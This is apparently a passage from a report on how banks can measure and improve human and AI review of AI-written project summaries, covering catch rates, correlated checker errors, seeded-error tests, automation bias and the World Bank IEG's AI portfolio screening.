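A second reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of errors than the first, even if the two are equally skilled and work independently, because the errors the first reviewer missed are likely to be harder to find. Suppose there are 200 errors, half easy and half hard, and each reviewer catches 90% of the easy errors they see and 30% of the hard ones. The first reviewer catches 60% overall and leaves 80 errors, 70 of them hard. The second finds 30 of those 80, or 38%, and 50 remain.

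If he also relies on her signature, he may find even fewer errors. If he finds 20% of the 80 errors she missed, he removes 16 and leaves 64. At 20 minutes a summary, his review takes about 3,300 hours, or more than 200 for each error he removes.

### Using a second AI as the checker

A bank might use another AI model as the second reviewer, since it can check all 10,000 summaries cheaply. The same problem arises if the two checkers tend to miss the same errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for the overlap. If two checkers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

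share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If one checker misses 10% of errors and another misses 5%, both will miss 0.5% of the errors if their misses are independent, but the share could be as high as 5% if they tend to miss the same ones. Testing each checker separately would not show how often their misses overlap. In the worked case, where each checker misses 40%, the share missed by both is 0.16 + 0.24ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Of the 200 errors, 32 remain if the correlation is zero and 64 remain if it is about 0.67.

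Choosing a model from a different family may help less than a bank would expect. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge the same claims, reading each model's judgement from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the activations another way, that share rose slightly. In the worked case, the same drop in correlation would reduce the remaining errors from about 49 to 44. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving the second checker's miss rate to 20% would reduce them to about 30, so the checker's accuracy probably matters more than its model family.

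There is still good reason not to let a model check its own work. In tests on medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges scored weaker models too highly, especially models from the judge's own provider, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

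In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written. A review by that model in a new session, combined with a review by a different model, found 57% of the errors, compared with 43% for two reviews by the original model. But the combination was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so this small experiment can't show whether the improvement came from using a different model or a more capable one.

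The evidence on how much AI checkers' mistakes overlap is mixed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the mistakes of three leading models overlapped by only 16% to 21%.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, found signs of both. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers. The best caught 71 errors and all of them together caught 93, so combining them helped a lot. But if the 11 systems in his ranking had missed errors independently, even one error would have been very unlikely to escape them all. Seven did, and all seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper, which is the same type of error as leaving eleven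 households out of a summary.

Pooling also creates work, because someone at the bank would have to sort through the comments. Those 11 systems made more than 3,600 on the ten papers, including duplicates, and Litvak did not measure how many were false alarms.

### Time, and the errors reviewers introduce

The table compares the arrangements at 20 minutes a review.

| Arrangement | Errors reviewers see | Errors removed | Errors left | Review time |
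|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 hours |
| Random 30% | 60 | 36 | 164 | 1,000 hours |
| Least confident 30%, containing 70% of errors | 140 | 84 | 116 | 1,000 hours |
| Everything, one reviewer | 200 | 120 | 80 | 3,333 hours |
| Everything, two reviewers, the second finding 20% of what the first missed | 200 | 136 | 64 | 6,667 hours |
| Everything, two independent reviewers | 200 | 168 | 32 | 6,667 hours |

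Cutting each review from 20 minutes to two reduces the time for 3,000 reviews from 1,000 hours to 100, but it also lowers the catch rate from 60%. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a formula from search theory in which the chance of finding an error after t minutes is 1 − exp(−t/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If 20 minutes gives a catch rate of 60%, two minutes gives about 9%. Reviewing the least confident 30% would then remove 12 errors instead of 84. Even 9% may be too high, since the formula assumes that reviewers start finding errors immediately, without first opening the file and working out what it is about.

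The quick review takes fewer hours for each error removed, about eight against 12 for the careful review, but it leaves 188 errors instead of 116. The choice between them depends on how much work and harm an error causes later. If correcting one after approval takes 40 hours of staff time, the careful review is well worth the extra hours, even before counting the harm to anyone outside the bank.

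Lijo also tested an AI reviewer on short financial briefs, some of which contained one wrong figure. It caught none of the errors when it couldn't look up any figures in the company filings, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine, which was enough to check every line. When Lijo told it that 3% of the drafts were wrong, instead of the true 30%, it checked much less and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. It let none through when given the true rate. Human reviewers may behave differently, but a bank's staff could plausibly also check less and miss more errors if they are told the AI is nearly always right.

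A more accurate AI may reduce errors in the final output by less than its error rate suggests, because the reviewer may relax. If one person reviews all of 10,000 outputs, an error rate of 2% and a catch rate of 60% leave 80 errors. If the error rate falls to 1% but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 20% of the errors, 80 still remain.

Human review can also introduce errors, as Gaube and colleagues warn. A random 3,000 summaries would include about 2,940 correct ones. If reviewers make 1% of those wrong, they add 29 errors while removing 36, so 1,000 hours of work reduce the total by only seven. Above a rate of about 1.2%, review adds more errors than it removes. Routing reduces this risk because it gives reviewers more errors to correct. At the same 1% rate, reviewing the least confident 3,000 summaries would also add 29 errors but would remove 84.

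### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

A bank can't calculate its catch rate from the errors that reviewers report, because it doesn't know how many they missed. It could have experts recheck a large sample, but at an error rate of 2% they would need to review about 2,500 summaries to find 50 errors. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found only one fabricated item, which five of six physicians removed. One item gives almost no evidence of how they would handle other errors.

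Seeding avoids this problem. The bank takes correct summaries, puts a known error in each and adds them unmarked to the normal review queue. It then counts how many of the errors reviewers correct, and removes the rest before anyone can use the summaries. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues cite precedents from the United States in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must test samples whose results only the assessor knows. Pistillo and colleagues propose similar tests for people who review AI agents' work at AI companies, and say that no company has published one.

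If reviewers find 35 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. At 70% coverage, that interval implies that between 87 and 122 of the 200 errors would remain. Finding 140 of 200 seeded errors would narrow the interval to about 63% to 76%. A test with 50 seeded errors can show that a review step is failing badly, but it can't reliably rank two reviewers who scored 66% and 74%.

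The result also depends on how hard the planted errors are to find. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every AI system detected more of them as they went from subtle to blatant. Litvak had to discard his first set because the models found the errors too easily, and he made the test harder by deleting text as well as altering it. A bank should plant copies of errors its AI has made, including omissions, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. It should also include unaltered summaries and count how many the reviewers make worse. Even then, the measured rate is probably too high because, as Pistillo and colleagues note, people who suspect a test tend to behave differently.

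Seeded errors placed directly in the reviewers' queue measure the catch rate, while those placed before the routing step measure coverage and catch rate together. If reviewers correct 84 out of 200 errors seeded before routing, the combined figure is 42%. A test of routing by confidence score needs real mistakes with the scores the model originally gave them, because an error that someone has typed into a finished summary has no genuine score.

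Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, point out that a reviewer at the end of a process may be unable to detect that the system failed to retrieve something earlier. If the software never opened the annex on displacement, and the officer's screen shows only the pages it did open, she will almost never catch the omission. The bank can test this by withholding the annex from the software and seeing whether anyone notices.

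The share of outputs that reviewers change is much easier to collect, but it doesn't measure the catch rate. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians corrected apparent factual errors but also often reorganised, moved and condensed text. A reviewer who rewrites 40% of the summaries may be improving the style and missing every wrong figure. If 2% of the summaries contain errors, a reviewer who corrects every error and makes no other edits would change only 2% of them, which could look like rubber-stamping.

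Before a bank stops reviewing a task altogether, it needs evidence about the AI's own error rate. According to Lijo, the bank needs about 3/q audited outputs in a row with no errors to be 95% confident that the rate is below q. For a limit of 0.5%, that means about 600 summaries, each checked against its source. If the bank changes the model or starts using it on a different kind of document, it should restart the count from zero.

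## Why reviewers miss errors and what helps them

Reviewers can miss errors even when they have the right document and know enough to understand it. Gaube and colleagues note that engineers and psychologists studied this problem in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production decades before banks adopted AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a founding work of this research, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the tasks designers couldn't automate, while taking away the routine practice that would keep them good at those tasks.

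Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) reviewed later research from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished complacency, which is relying on a system's advice, from bias, which is adopting the advice without an independent check. They attributed both to how people divide their limited attention. On this account, even a conscientious reviewer can miss an error. For example, an officer with six files due on Friday gives most of her attention to those where she expects problems, and she doesn't expect them from software that has been right for months.

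### How a missed error comes about

Suppose the officer with the irrigation file has used the summarising software for a year, and 2% of its summaries contain a serious error. She checks every summary closely in her first weeks, but there is about a 55% chance (0.98^30) that none of the first 30 has one. After a run like that, she could reasonably check less. The habit may last, because early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later, according to research cited in *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

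Accepting a summary also takes one click, while rejecting it means finding the right page and rewriting the text. Bengio and colleagues say that people's preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts automation bias.

The reviewer reads in the summary that the project will displace nobody before she opens the environmental assessment. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see (anchoring) and to favour evidence for what they already believe (confirmation bias). When she then reads that the reservoir will not reach the village centre, this seems to support the summary, so she may stop reading long before page 212.

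Serious errors are also rare. If she reviews 15 summaries a week, one will contain a serious error about every three weeks. People get worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer. This effect is well documented, and *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) draws on it.

Loss of skill is probably the slowest of these mechanisms. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to find tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after they began using it. This is only one study of a very different job, but an officer who seldom reads a full environmental assessment could plausibly forget what one should contain, and she needs that knowledge to notice omissions in a summary.

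*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that these mechanisms can lead to. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the officer repeats the claim that nobody will move. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it.

### An experiment on checking figures in company reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested several of these mechanisms in *Bias in the Loop*, using a task quite similar to a bank's. They asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors.

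The researchers randomly varied three conditions. Some participants had to enter the right figure when they rejected one, while others only had to reject it. The first three figures a participant saw were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. The researchers then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

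Participants caught some types of error much more often than others. The last column of the table gives a comparable error in a project summary.

| Error in the AI's figure | Share caught | Comparable error in a project summary |
|---|---|---|
| A misspelt or invented number | 82% | 4,500 hectares instead of 5,400 |
| A real number from the wrong year or emissions category | About 77% | Last year's budget presented as this year's |
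| A number that breaks the definitions given for the task | 31% | A resettlement count that leaves out families who lose only farmland |

Participants had the definitions at the bottom of every screen but didn't understand them, so they missed most errors of the third type and also rejected correct work. For example, only 21% properly handled one correct figure, which looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity.

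Participants who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections, and Bengio and colleagues cite this effect of extra effort as evidence of automation bias. These participants let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. The extra work seems to have made people reluctant to reject any figure, right or wrong. For a bank, missing a resettlement error can be far worse than rewriting a correct sentence, so requiring reviewers to enter the right figure could still do more harm than good.

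Three correct figures at the start did not make participants more trusting later. This counts against the idea that trust forms within minutes, but the effect of a year of daily use could be different. Participants' general attitudes to AI mattered more. Among those who had completed a survey a week earlier, people who viewed AI favourably missed more errors. Sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have differed in other ways.

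### Two studies of confirmation bias

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people judging AI answers in fields they didn't know. In the first study, 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They answered each question on their own, discussed it with the AI model GPT-3.5, and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right for three of the four.

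Participants started at about 55% accuracy and reached 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting the model's direct answer every time. They moved towards its answer less when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good answers from bad, but not enough to do better than accepting every answer.

People in the second study had better conditions for checking. The 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer and argument from GPT-4 and spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that GPT-4's answers were usually but not always right. After the research they were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims, even if that support didn't settle the question.

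Ten other people did the same research without seeing an AI answer and were about as accurate, at 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen an AI answer, but two others scored 50% and 58%. A group of ten is too small to show that seeing the AI's answer made the 106 less accurate.

### Do people and AI do better together?

These results fit an earlier analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while combinations did better at creating content. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding people usually made the result worse when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues found no average loss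 when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

*Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) reports research in which adding a human monitor made people more willing to use automated decisions but made those decisions less accurate.

The later work by Recchia and colleagues also helps explain when a person and a model do better together than either does alone. They reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people assisted by a model beat both the model and unassisted people. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from people answering what they already knew and accepting the model's answer for the rest. This advantage shrinks as models cover more of what people know. A bank officer keeps it where she has information the software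 lacks, for instance from visiting the valley and seeing the houses.

### Professionals who resisted the AI's advice

Reviewers don't always defer to AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, about half from banking and half from human resources. Each participant chose between two applicants for a loan or a job, 12 times, based on their gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score.

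The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups. The first had no AI. The second received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a simple arithmetic task and played a lending game, and the professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

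Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. The researchers therefore call this algorithm aversion (a tendency to reject a machine's advice) rather than automation bias.

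But resisting the AI did not protect applicants from its discrimination. Without AI, participants favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic one turned it into discrimination against women. Participants were about equally sceptical of both systems, but effective oversight would have required them to reject the discriminatory advice more often. Similarly, a bank's officers could change 40% of AI summaries but choose the wrong ones.

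Other hiring research has found much stronger deference. Norton (2026) reports that recruiters follow AI's biased hiring recommendations 90% of the time. Experimental design may explain part of the gap. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington study in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five had equal credentials, so their qualifications gave participants little reason to depart from a biased recommendation. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw real differences between applicants and had stated their own preferences beforehand.

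Evidence from experts is also mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) examined 37 studies of AI that supports data analysis and decisions. It reports that many studies found automation bias, others found little or none, and studies of domain experts disagreed about whether experts show it. It attributes part of the problem to studies that lack a realistic context or don't test the system's intended users. Results from online workers may therefore be a poor guide to how an environmental specialist reads an assessment. In one case of successful oversight at work, however, child welfare experts in the UK corrected an algorithm's wrong advice, according to *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* in The Parliament Magazine.

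Knowing a little about AI may not protect people from automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries using scenarios about national security. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge and levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The survey didn't test the same people before and after training, but a bank shouldn't assume that a short AI course will make its staff more critical.

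### From a single screen to a 600-page file

In the emissions experiment, the number and the table that disproved it were on the same screen. The irrigation officer has to find the relevant page among 600 before she can compare anything. Her catch rate for the displacement claim could therefore be far below the 77% or 82% in the table, even if she reads better than an online worker.

Errors were also much more common in the experiments than they are likely to be in a bank. Four of the seven figures that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong, as were a quarter of the answers in the studies by Recchia and colleagues. A reviewer who sees an error in only 2% of summaries has less reason to stay alert. The 2025 studies of confirmation bias used models released in 2023. Newer models make fewer errors, but those errors may be harder to spot.

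On the other hand, bank specialists know their subject, and their careers and colleagues give them reasons to be careful. Their knowledge should help most with the third type of error in the table, because catching it depends on understanding a definition. But it helps only within their own field. A financial analyst checking a claim about resettlement may be in much the same position as a freelancer checking a claim about surgery.

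Overseeing an AI agent that writes software is closer to reviewing a long file, because a faulty program can look fine until someone tests the right part. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave participants tasks in which the agent's work contained a defect with no visible sign of failure. Participants who missed the defect often felt highly confident. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study of this kind with 36 participants and attributes the misses to generic checks that could not have revealed the particular defect.

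The officer could do a generic check of the irrigation summary by seeing whether it reads well and its totals add up. A diagnostic check means looking for something that should be in the file if the summary is wrong. For example, she could search the assessment for "household", "land acquisition" and "compensation", which might take five minutes and would probably lead her to page 212.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

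*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides most remedies for over-reliance on AI into two kinds. Some make people consider the evidence for themselves, and others help them understand the AI and how reliable it is. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer is a remedy of the first kind, and *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which it reduced over-reliance.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that people are more likely to adopt an AI's answer when they are less confident in their own. The study looked at 206 cases in which one of 27 people answered a question and then saw a different answer from an AI. People with the least confidence in their own answer switched to the AI's 81.8% of the time, while those with the most confidence switched 35.9% of the time. The pattern held after accounting for whether the person and the AI were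 right.

A confident first judgement therefore makes people harder to sway, whether the AI is right or wrong, so it raises the catch rate only if that judgement is good. Participants in both studies by Recchia and colleagues also recorded their own view first, but this did little to help them catch errors, probably because most were close to guessing. Recording a view first suits an environmental specialist asked about displacement much better than a generalist asked to judge a whole project.

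Doing this for the entire irrigation file would also take 20 hours, because the file is 600 pages long. A quicker version is to do it only for one or two questions where an error would do serious harm. A specialist could read the 25 pages on land and livelihoods in 50 minutes, write down how many households will lose homes or land, and only then open the summary. The specialist would then have an independent figure to check the summary against, and the rest of the summary would get ordinary review.

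### Links to source passages

Links make checking easier, and some other aids seem to work for the same reason. *Trusting the Tool* cites a finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. If a two-page summary contains 30 factual statements and each linked page takes two minutes to read, checking them all takes an hour.

Links probably help reviewers catch more false statements, provided that reviewers open them and the linked passage shows the error. But a link can lead to a passage that seems to support a wrong claim. The summary's sentence about displacement might link to a paragraph saying that no houses stand on the dam site, while the eleven households live in the area that will flood. The freelancers' research showed that finding partial support can make people more confident in a wrong answer.

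Showing reviewers evidence against the AI's answer as well as for it may help them catch errors. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues showed half the participants AI-written arguments for both possible answers. These participants were more accurate than the others when the model's own answer was wrong, but the benefit across all questions was not statistically significant. A bank could similarly ask its software for the passages that most strongly contradict a claim. This takes little extra computing but gives the officer more to read, so it makes most sense for claims that could change the bank's decision.

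Links can't reveal omissions, so a reviewer also needs a list of what the summary should contain, and the quality of that list matters. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, half the freelancers received AI-written research questions to help them check the answers. Experts thought only about 40% of these questions were likely to be useful, and the freelancers who received them did no better, with 73% accuracy compared with 74% for those who didn't. A list written by the bank's own specialists might work better, but it would take them time to write and someone would have to keep it up to date.

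### Explanations and marks of uncertainty

It is unclear whether reviewers catch more errors when they see an explanation of why the AI gave an answer, although such explanations are appealing because software can produce them easily. Ziadeh and Knoche found that explanations made people more confident in their conclusions in some studies and more doubtful in another. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

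Fluent text may make the problem worse. *Trusting the Tool* also cites a finding that fluent AI assistance gave people a strong feeling of understanding but the least learning. If the software's explanation is that "the assessment identifies no permanent displacement", the officer has a second well-written version of the same error. Unless an explanation includes something she can easily check, it may make her more confident without making her more accurate.

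*First Impressions* (2026) found that combining explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made decisions more accurate in an experiment on predicting diabetes. The improvement may have come mainly from the reflection, which required people to think about the evidence. Reflection also takes time, which removes much of the cost advantage.

Marking uncertain passages is another option that takes little effort. *First Impressions* cites research in which showing a model's confidence score helped people adjust their trust in it. But reviewers who trust the model the right amount don't necessarily catch more errors. Highlighting directs their attention, so it helps only if the highlights are where the errors are.

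Suppose reviewers normally catch 60% of errors. With highlighting, they catch 80% of the errors in highlighted passages but only 20% of those elsewhere, because they skim the unhighlighted text. If the highlights cover 70% of the errors, the overall catch rate is 62%, hardly better than before. If they cover half, it falls to 50%. A confident mistake like the displacement claim might not be highlighted, and the passage containing it would look safer to reviewers than if nothing were highlighted. A bank should therefore test the highlighting on its own documents before relying on it.

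### Seeded errors as training

Seeded errors can measure a catch rate, but banks might also hope that they keep reviewers alert. *Looks Fine to Me* offers some evidence that people are more alert just after a failure, but that the effect fades quickly. When a task with a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The numbers are small and the researchers call the evidence suggestive, but if the effect disappears after one correct task, it would be of little use in a queue where nearly everything is correct.

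Adding more seeded errors would at least make errors less rare. If reviewers check 3,000 summaries and 60 contain real errors, adding 150 summaries with seeded errors would mean that about one summary in 15 has an error, instead of one in 50. At 20 minutes each, the extra reviews would take the bank's reviewers 50 hours, on top of the time needed to write the errors.

Reviewers may learn more if the bank shows them what they missed. Professionals interviewed after the Joint Research Centre's experiment complained that they received no feedback on their own performance or the AI's. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. But in *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who saw the results of one round did not adjust their confidence in the next, so a score alone may not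 be enough. Explaining the rule behind each missed error might help more, particularly when the error involves a definition, such as what counts as resettlement.

Bengio and colleagues mention a related proposal, "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether staff rely too much on AI. Such drills are a reasonable way to find weak spots, but there is not yet good evidence that they raise the catch rate for long.

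### Workload limits

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with four groups of experts from psychology and computer science. Participants had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or making sure that it graded borderline cases fairly. The study recorded participants' experiences, not how many errors they caught, but reviewers who find a task pointless are unlikely to do it well for months.

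There is fairly good but not conclusive evidence that reviewers catch more errors when they take more time. Recchia and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when people were under greater mental load. In the emissions experiment, participants who spent longer let fewer errors through once the researchers allowed for other differences, although they also rejected more correct figures. *Looks Fine to Me* found that people who caught the silent defects tended to spend longer and pause more. In these two experiments, careful people may have chosen to take more time, so the extra time may not be why they caught more errors. Reviewers can also use extra time to build confidence in a wrong answer, as the freelancers who had 20 minutes for each question did.

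Limiting continuous reviewing makes sense because vigilance declines over a long session, and it doesn't have to increase the total hours. At 20 minutes a summary, 3,000 reviews take 1,000 hours whether each reviewer does 24 a day or 12. At 12 a day, finishing by the same date requires twice as many reviewers, each of whom spends half the day on other work. The extra work is mainly in training and scheduling, and reviewers' other duties may help them keep the skills they need for reviewing.

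Choosing a different AI system can also reduce reviewers' workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. For 10,000 summaries, a difference of that size would mean 960 fewer reviews, or 320 fewer hours of work.

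Beck and colleagues suggest having different people judge an output and correct it, so that reviewers don't let errors through to save themselves work. The irrigation officer could mark the displacement claim as wrong and leave it for a colleague to correct. Judging by their results, reviewers would probably then reject more correct work as well as more wrong work. The extra handover is worthwhile where a missed error would have serious consequences.

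### Personal accountability

Making someone personally accountable for a decision takes little effort, since the bank only has to attach a name to it. Bengio and colleagues list greater accountability among the remedies researchers have proposed for automation bias with non-AI systems, and note that the strength of the bias seems to vary with accountability. They don't report how many more errors accountability helps people catch.

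Offering people money did not clearly help them catch errors in three experiments. The £0.75 bonus had no clear effect in the emissions experiment, though it was small and only the top 10% could get it. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, telling people about a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference. Partway through the second, the researchers began paying $15 for each right answer, but accuracy among people who saw only the AI's answer stayed at 74%. Participants still became more confident in wrong answers. These results suggest that lack of motivation was not the main reason people missed errors, though a bonus isn't the same as having to defend a decision to a manager.

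Accountability is more likely to help if it changes what reviewers do. Requiring only the officer's signature gives her a reason to worry about the displacement claim but doesn't help her find the relevant passage on page 212. A bank could require her to record the page where she checked each critical claim, which might take ten minutes for a summary with five such claims. Someone could then question a weak check before the proposal moves on.

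A reviewer also needs to know when she may overrule the AI. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Without it, officers who expect blame for every missed error may start rewriting correct summaries, while those who expect trouble for delaying a project may let doubtful ones through.

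## Evaluation: classifying and summarising project documents

Few development banks have published enough about how they review AI output to allow a comparison with these experiments. The best-documented case is the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG), which assesses the results of World Bank Group projects and reports to the Board instead of to management. Its evaluators read large numbers of project documents and have used AI for some of this work since at least 2018, according to IEG's AI strategy.

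An evaluation of the Bank's work on biodiversity, for example, must first identify which of several thousand projects were related to biodiversity. Evaluators call this set of projects a portfolio. A mistake in the portfolio seldom harms anyone directly, but it can distort the percentages in the final report, which the Bank may then use to design new projects.

### How the biodiversity evaluation chose its projects

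In August 2024, the Independent Evaluation Group described its method in an approach paper, the plan it publishes before an evaluation. For the part on conservation, staff began with projects that already carried the Bank's biodiversity code. They read these projects' objectives and the titles of their components and indicators, and drew up 22 search terms, including "wildlife", "poaching" and "protected area". Searching project descriptions for these terms expanded the list to 1,109 projects, of which 514 involved lending.

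The team then sorted the lending projects with Mistral 7b, a small open language model that ran offline on a desktop computer at the Bank. The team wrote one prompt for each of the Bank's three types of lending, with instructions and examples, and refined the prompts by testing them. For an ordinary investment project, the model received the objectives, components and indicators. It returned "in" or "out" with a brief explanation that had to be based on that text. After staff checked the results by hand, 141 lending projects remained. For the part on farming, forestry and similar sectors, the same method reduced 1,369 lending projects to 394.

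The explanation is useful here because a reviewer can compare it with a few lines of text in a minute or so. But it can't reveal conservation work that appears only in an annex, because the model never received the annex.

Each step can also lose relevant projects that later steps don't recover. A project with no biodiversity code and none of the 22 terms in its description never reached the model. If the search finds 90% of relevant projects and the model keeps 75% of those, the final list can include at most 67.5% of relevant projects, however carefully staff check the ones the model kept.

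The model also sorted only projects for which all the necessary text was available, and the paper does not explain what happened to the others. Staff screened the investments of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, without AI. They found 32 investments with no text on the public portal and left them for later review. An AI screen should likewise send any document it can't classify to a person instead of rejecting it.

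It is less clear whether staff checked the projects that the model rejected. Harsh Anuj, a data scientist at the Independent Evaluation Group, said in the group's *An AI Journey of Discovery with IEG's Harsh Anuj* that it always has people in the loop "to validate every AI-generated output". Taken literally, this includes every rejection. The approach paper refers only to manual verification and doesn't give the number of decisions that staff reversed.

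Checking all 514 projects would have been feasible, taking about 43 hours at five minutes each. If staff did this, the model's main contribution was an initial classification, which could have influenced the reviewers. If they checked only the projects marked "in", they saved many of those hours but missed any the model had wrongly rejected.

### A self-service tool and a fixed scheme

The group has since built iπ, the IEG Portfolio Identifier, a cloud application that lets staff select a portfolio themselves. It analyses project documents, assesses whether each project fits a theme and gives a reason for including or excluding it. The Independent Evaluation Group's *FY27 Work Program and Budget and FY28-29 Indicative Plan* says that the tool saves substantial time and that a significant portion of staff have used it. The plan does not report what share of relevant projects iπ finds.

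With self-service tools, an evaluator who knows health or transport can now define the theme and judge the results with less help from a data scientist. She probably knows more than the data scientist about what belongs in the portfolio, but less about how the software fails. Because many evaluations use the same tool, a weakness such as poor handling of projects with little documentation could recur in all of them without any single team noticing. Someone therefore has to compare results across teams, which is the systemic oversight that Gaube and colleagues recommend.

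Once they have a portfolio, evaluators sort what is in it. At a session called the Independent Evaluation Group's *AI in Action*, the evaluation officer Mercedes Vellez presented a five-stage process for sorting more than 1,000 project documents by type of intervention. The event's description names four elements:

- The team develops a taxonomy from the material itself and fixes it before the main classification starts.
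- A language model assigns documents to categories at several levels, from broad to narrow.
- The team compares the model's labels with human ones.
- It repeats its quality checks and makes corrections.

A fixed taxonomy gives reviewers the same definitions to check labels against. A taxonomy with several levels makes labels more informative but gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If the model is right 90% of the time at each of three levels, and the errors are independent, only 73% of documents get a fully correct label. An accuracy figure for the broadest level alone would hide this, so the model's labels have to be compared with human labels at each level separately.

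Checking a prompt repeatedly against the same documents can make it look more accurate than it is. Suppose a team labels 200 of 1,000 documents, adjusts its prompt until the model gets nearly all of them right, and reports that result. The prompt may fit those 200 documents better than the other 800. The Independent Evaluation Group therefore advises teams to keep the documents they use for developing prompts separate from those they use for the final test.

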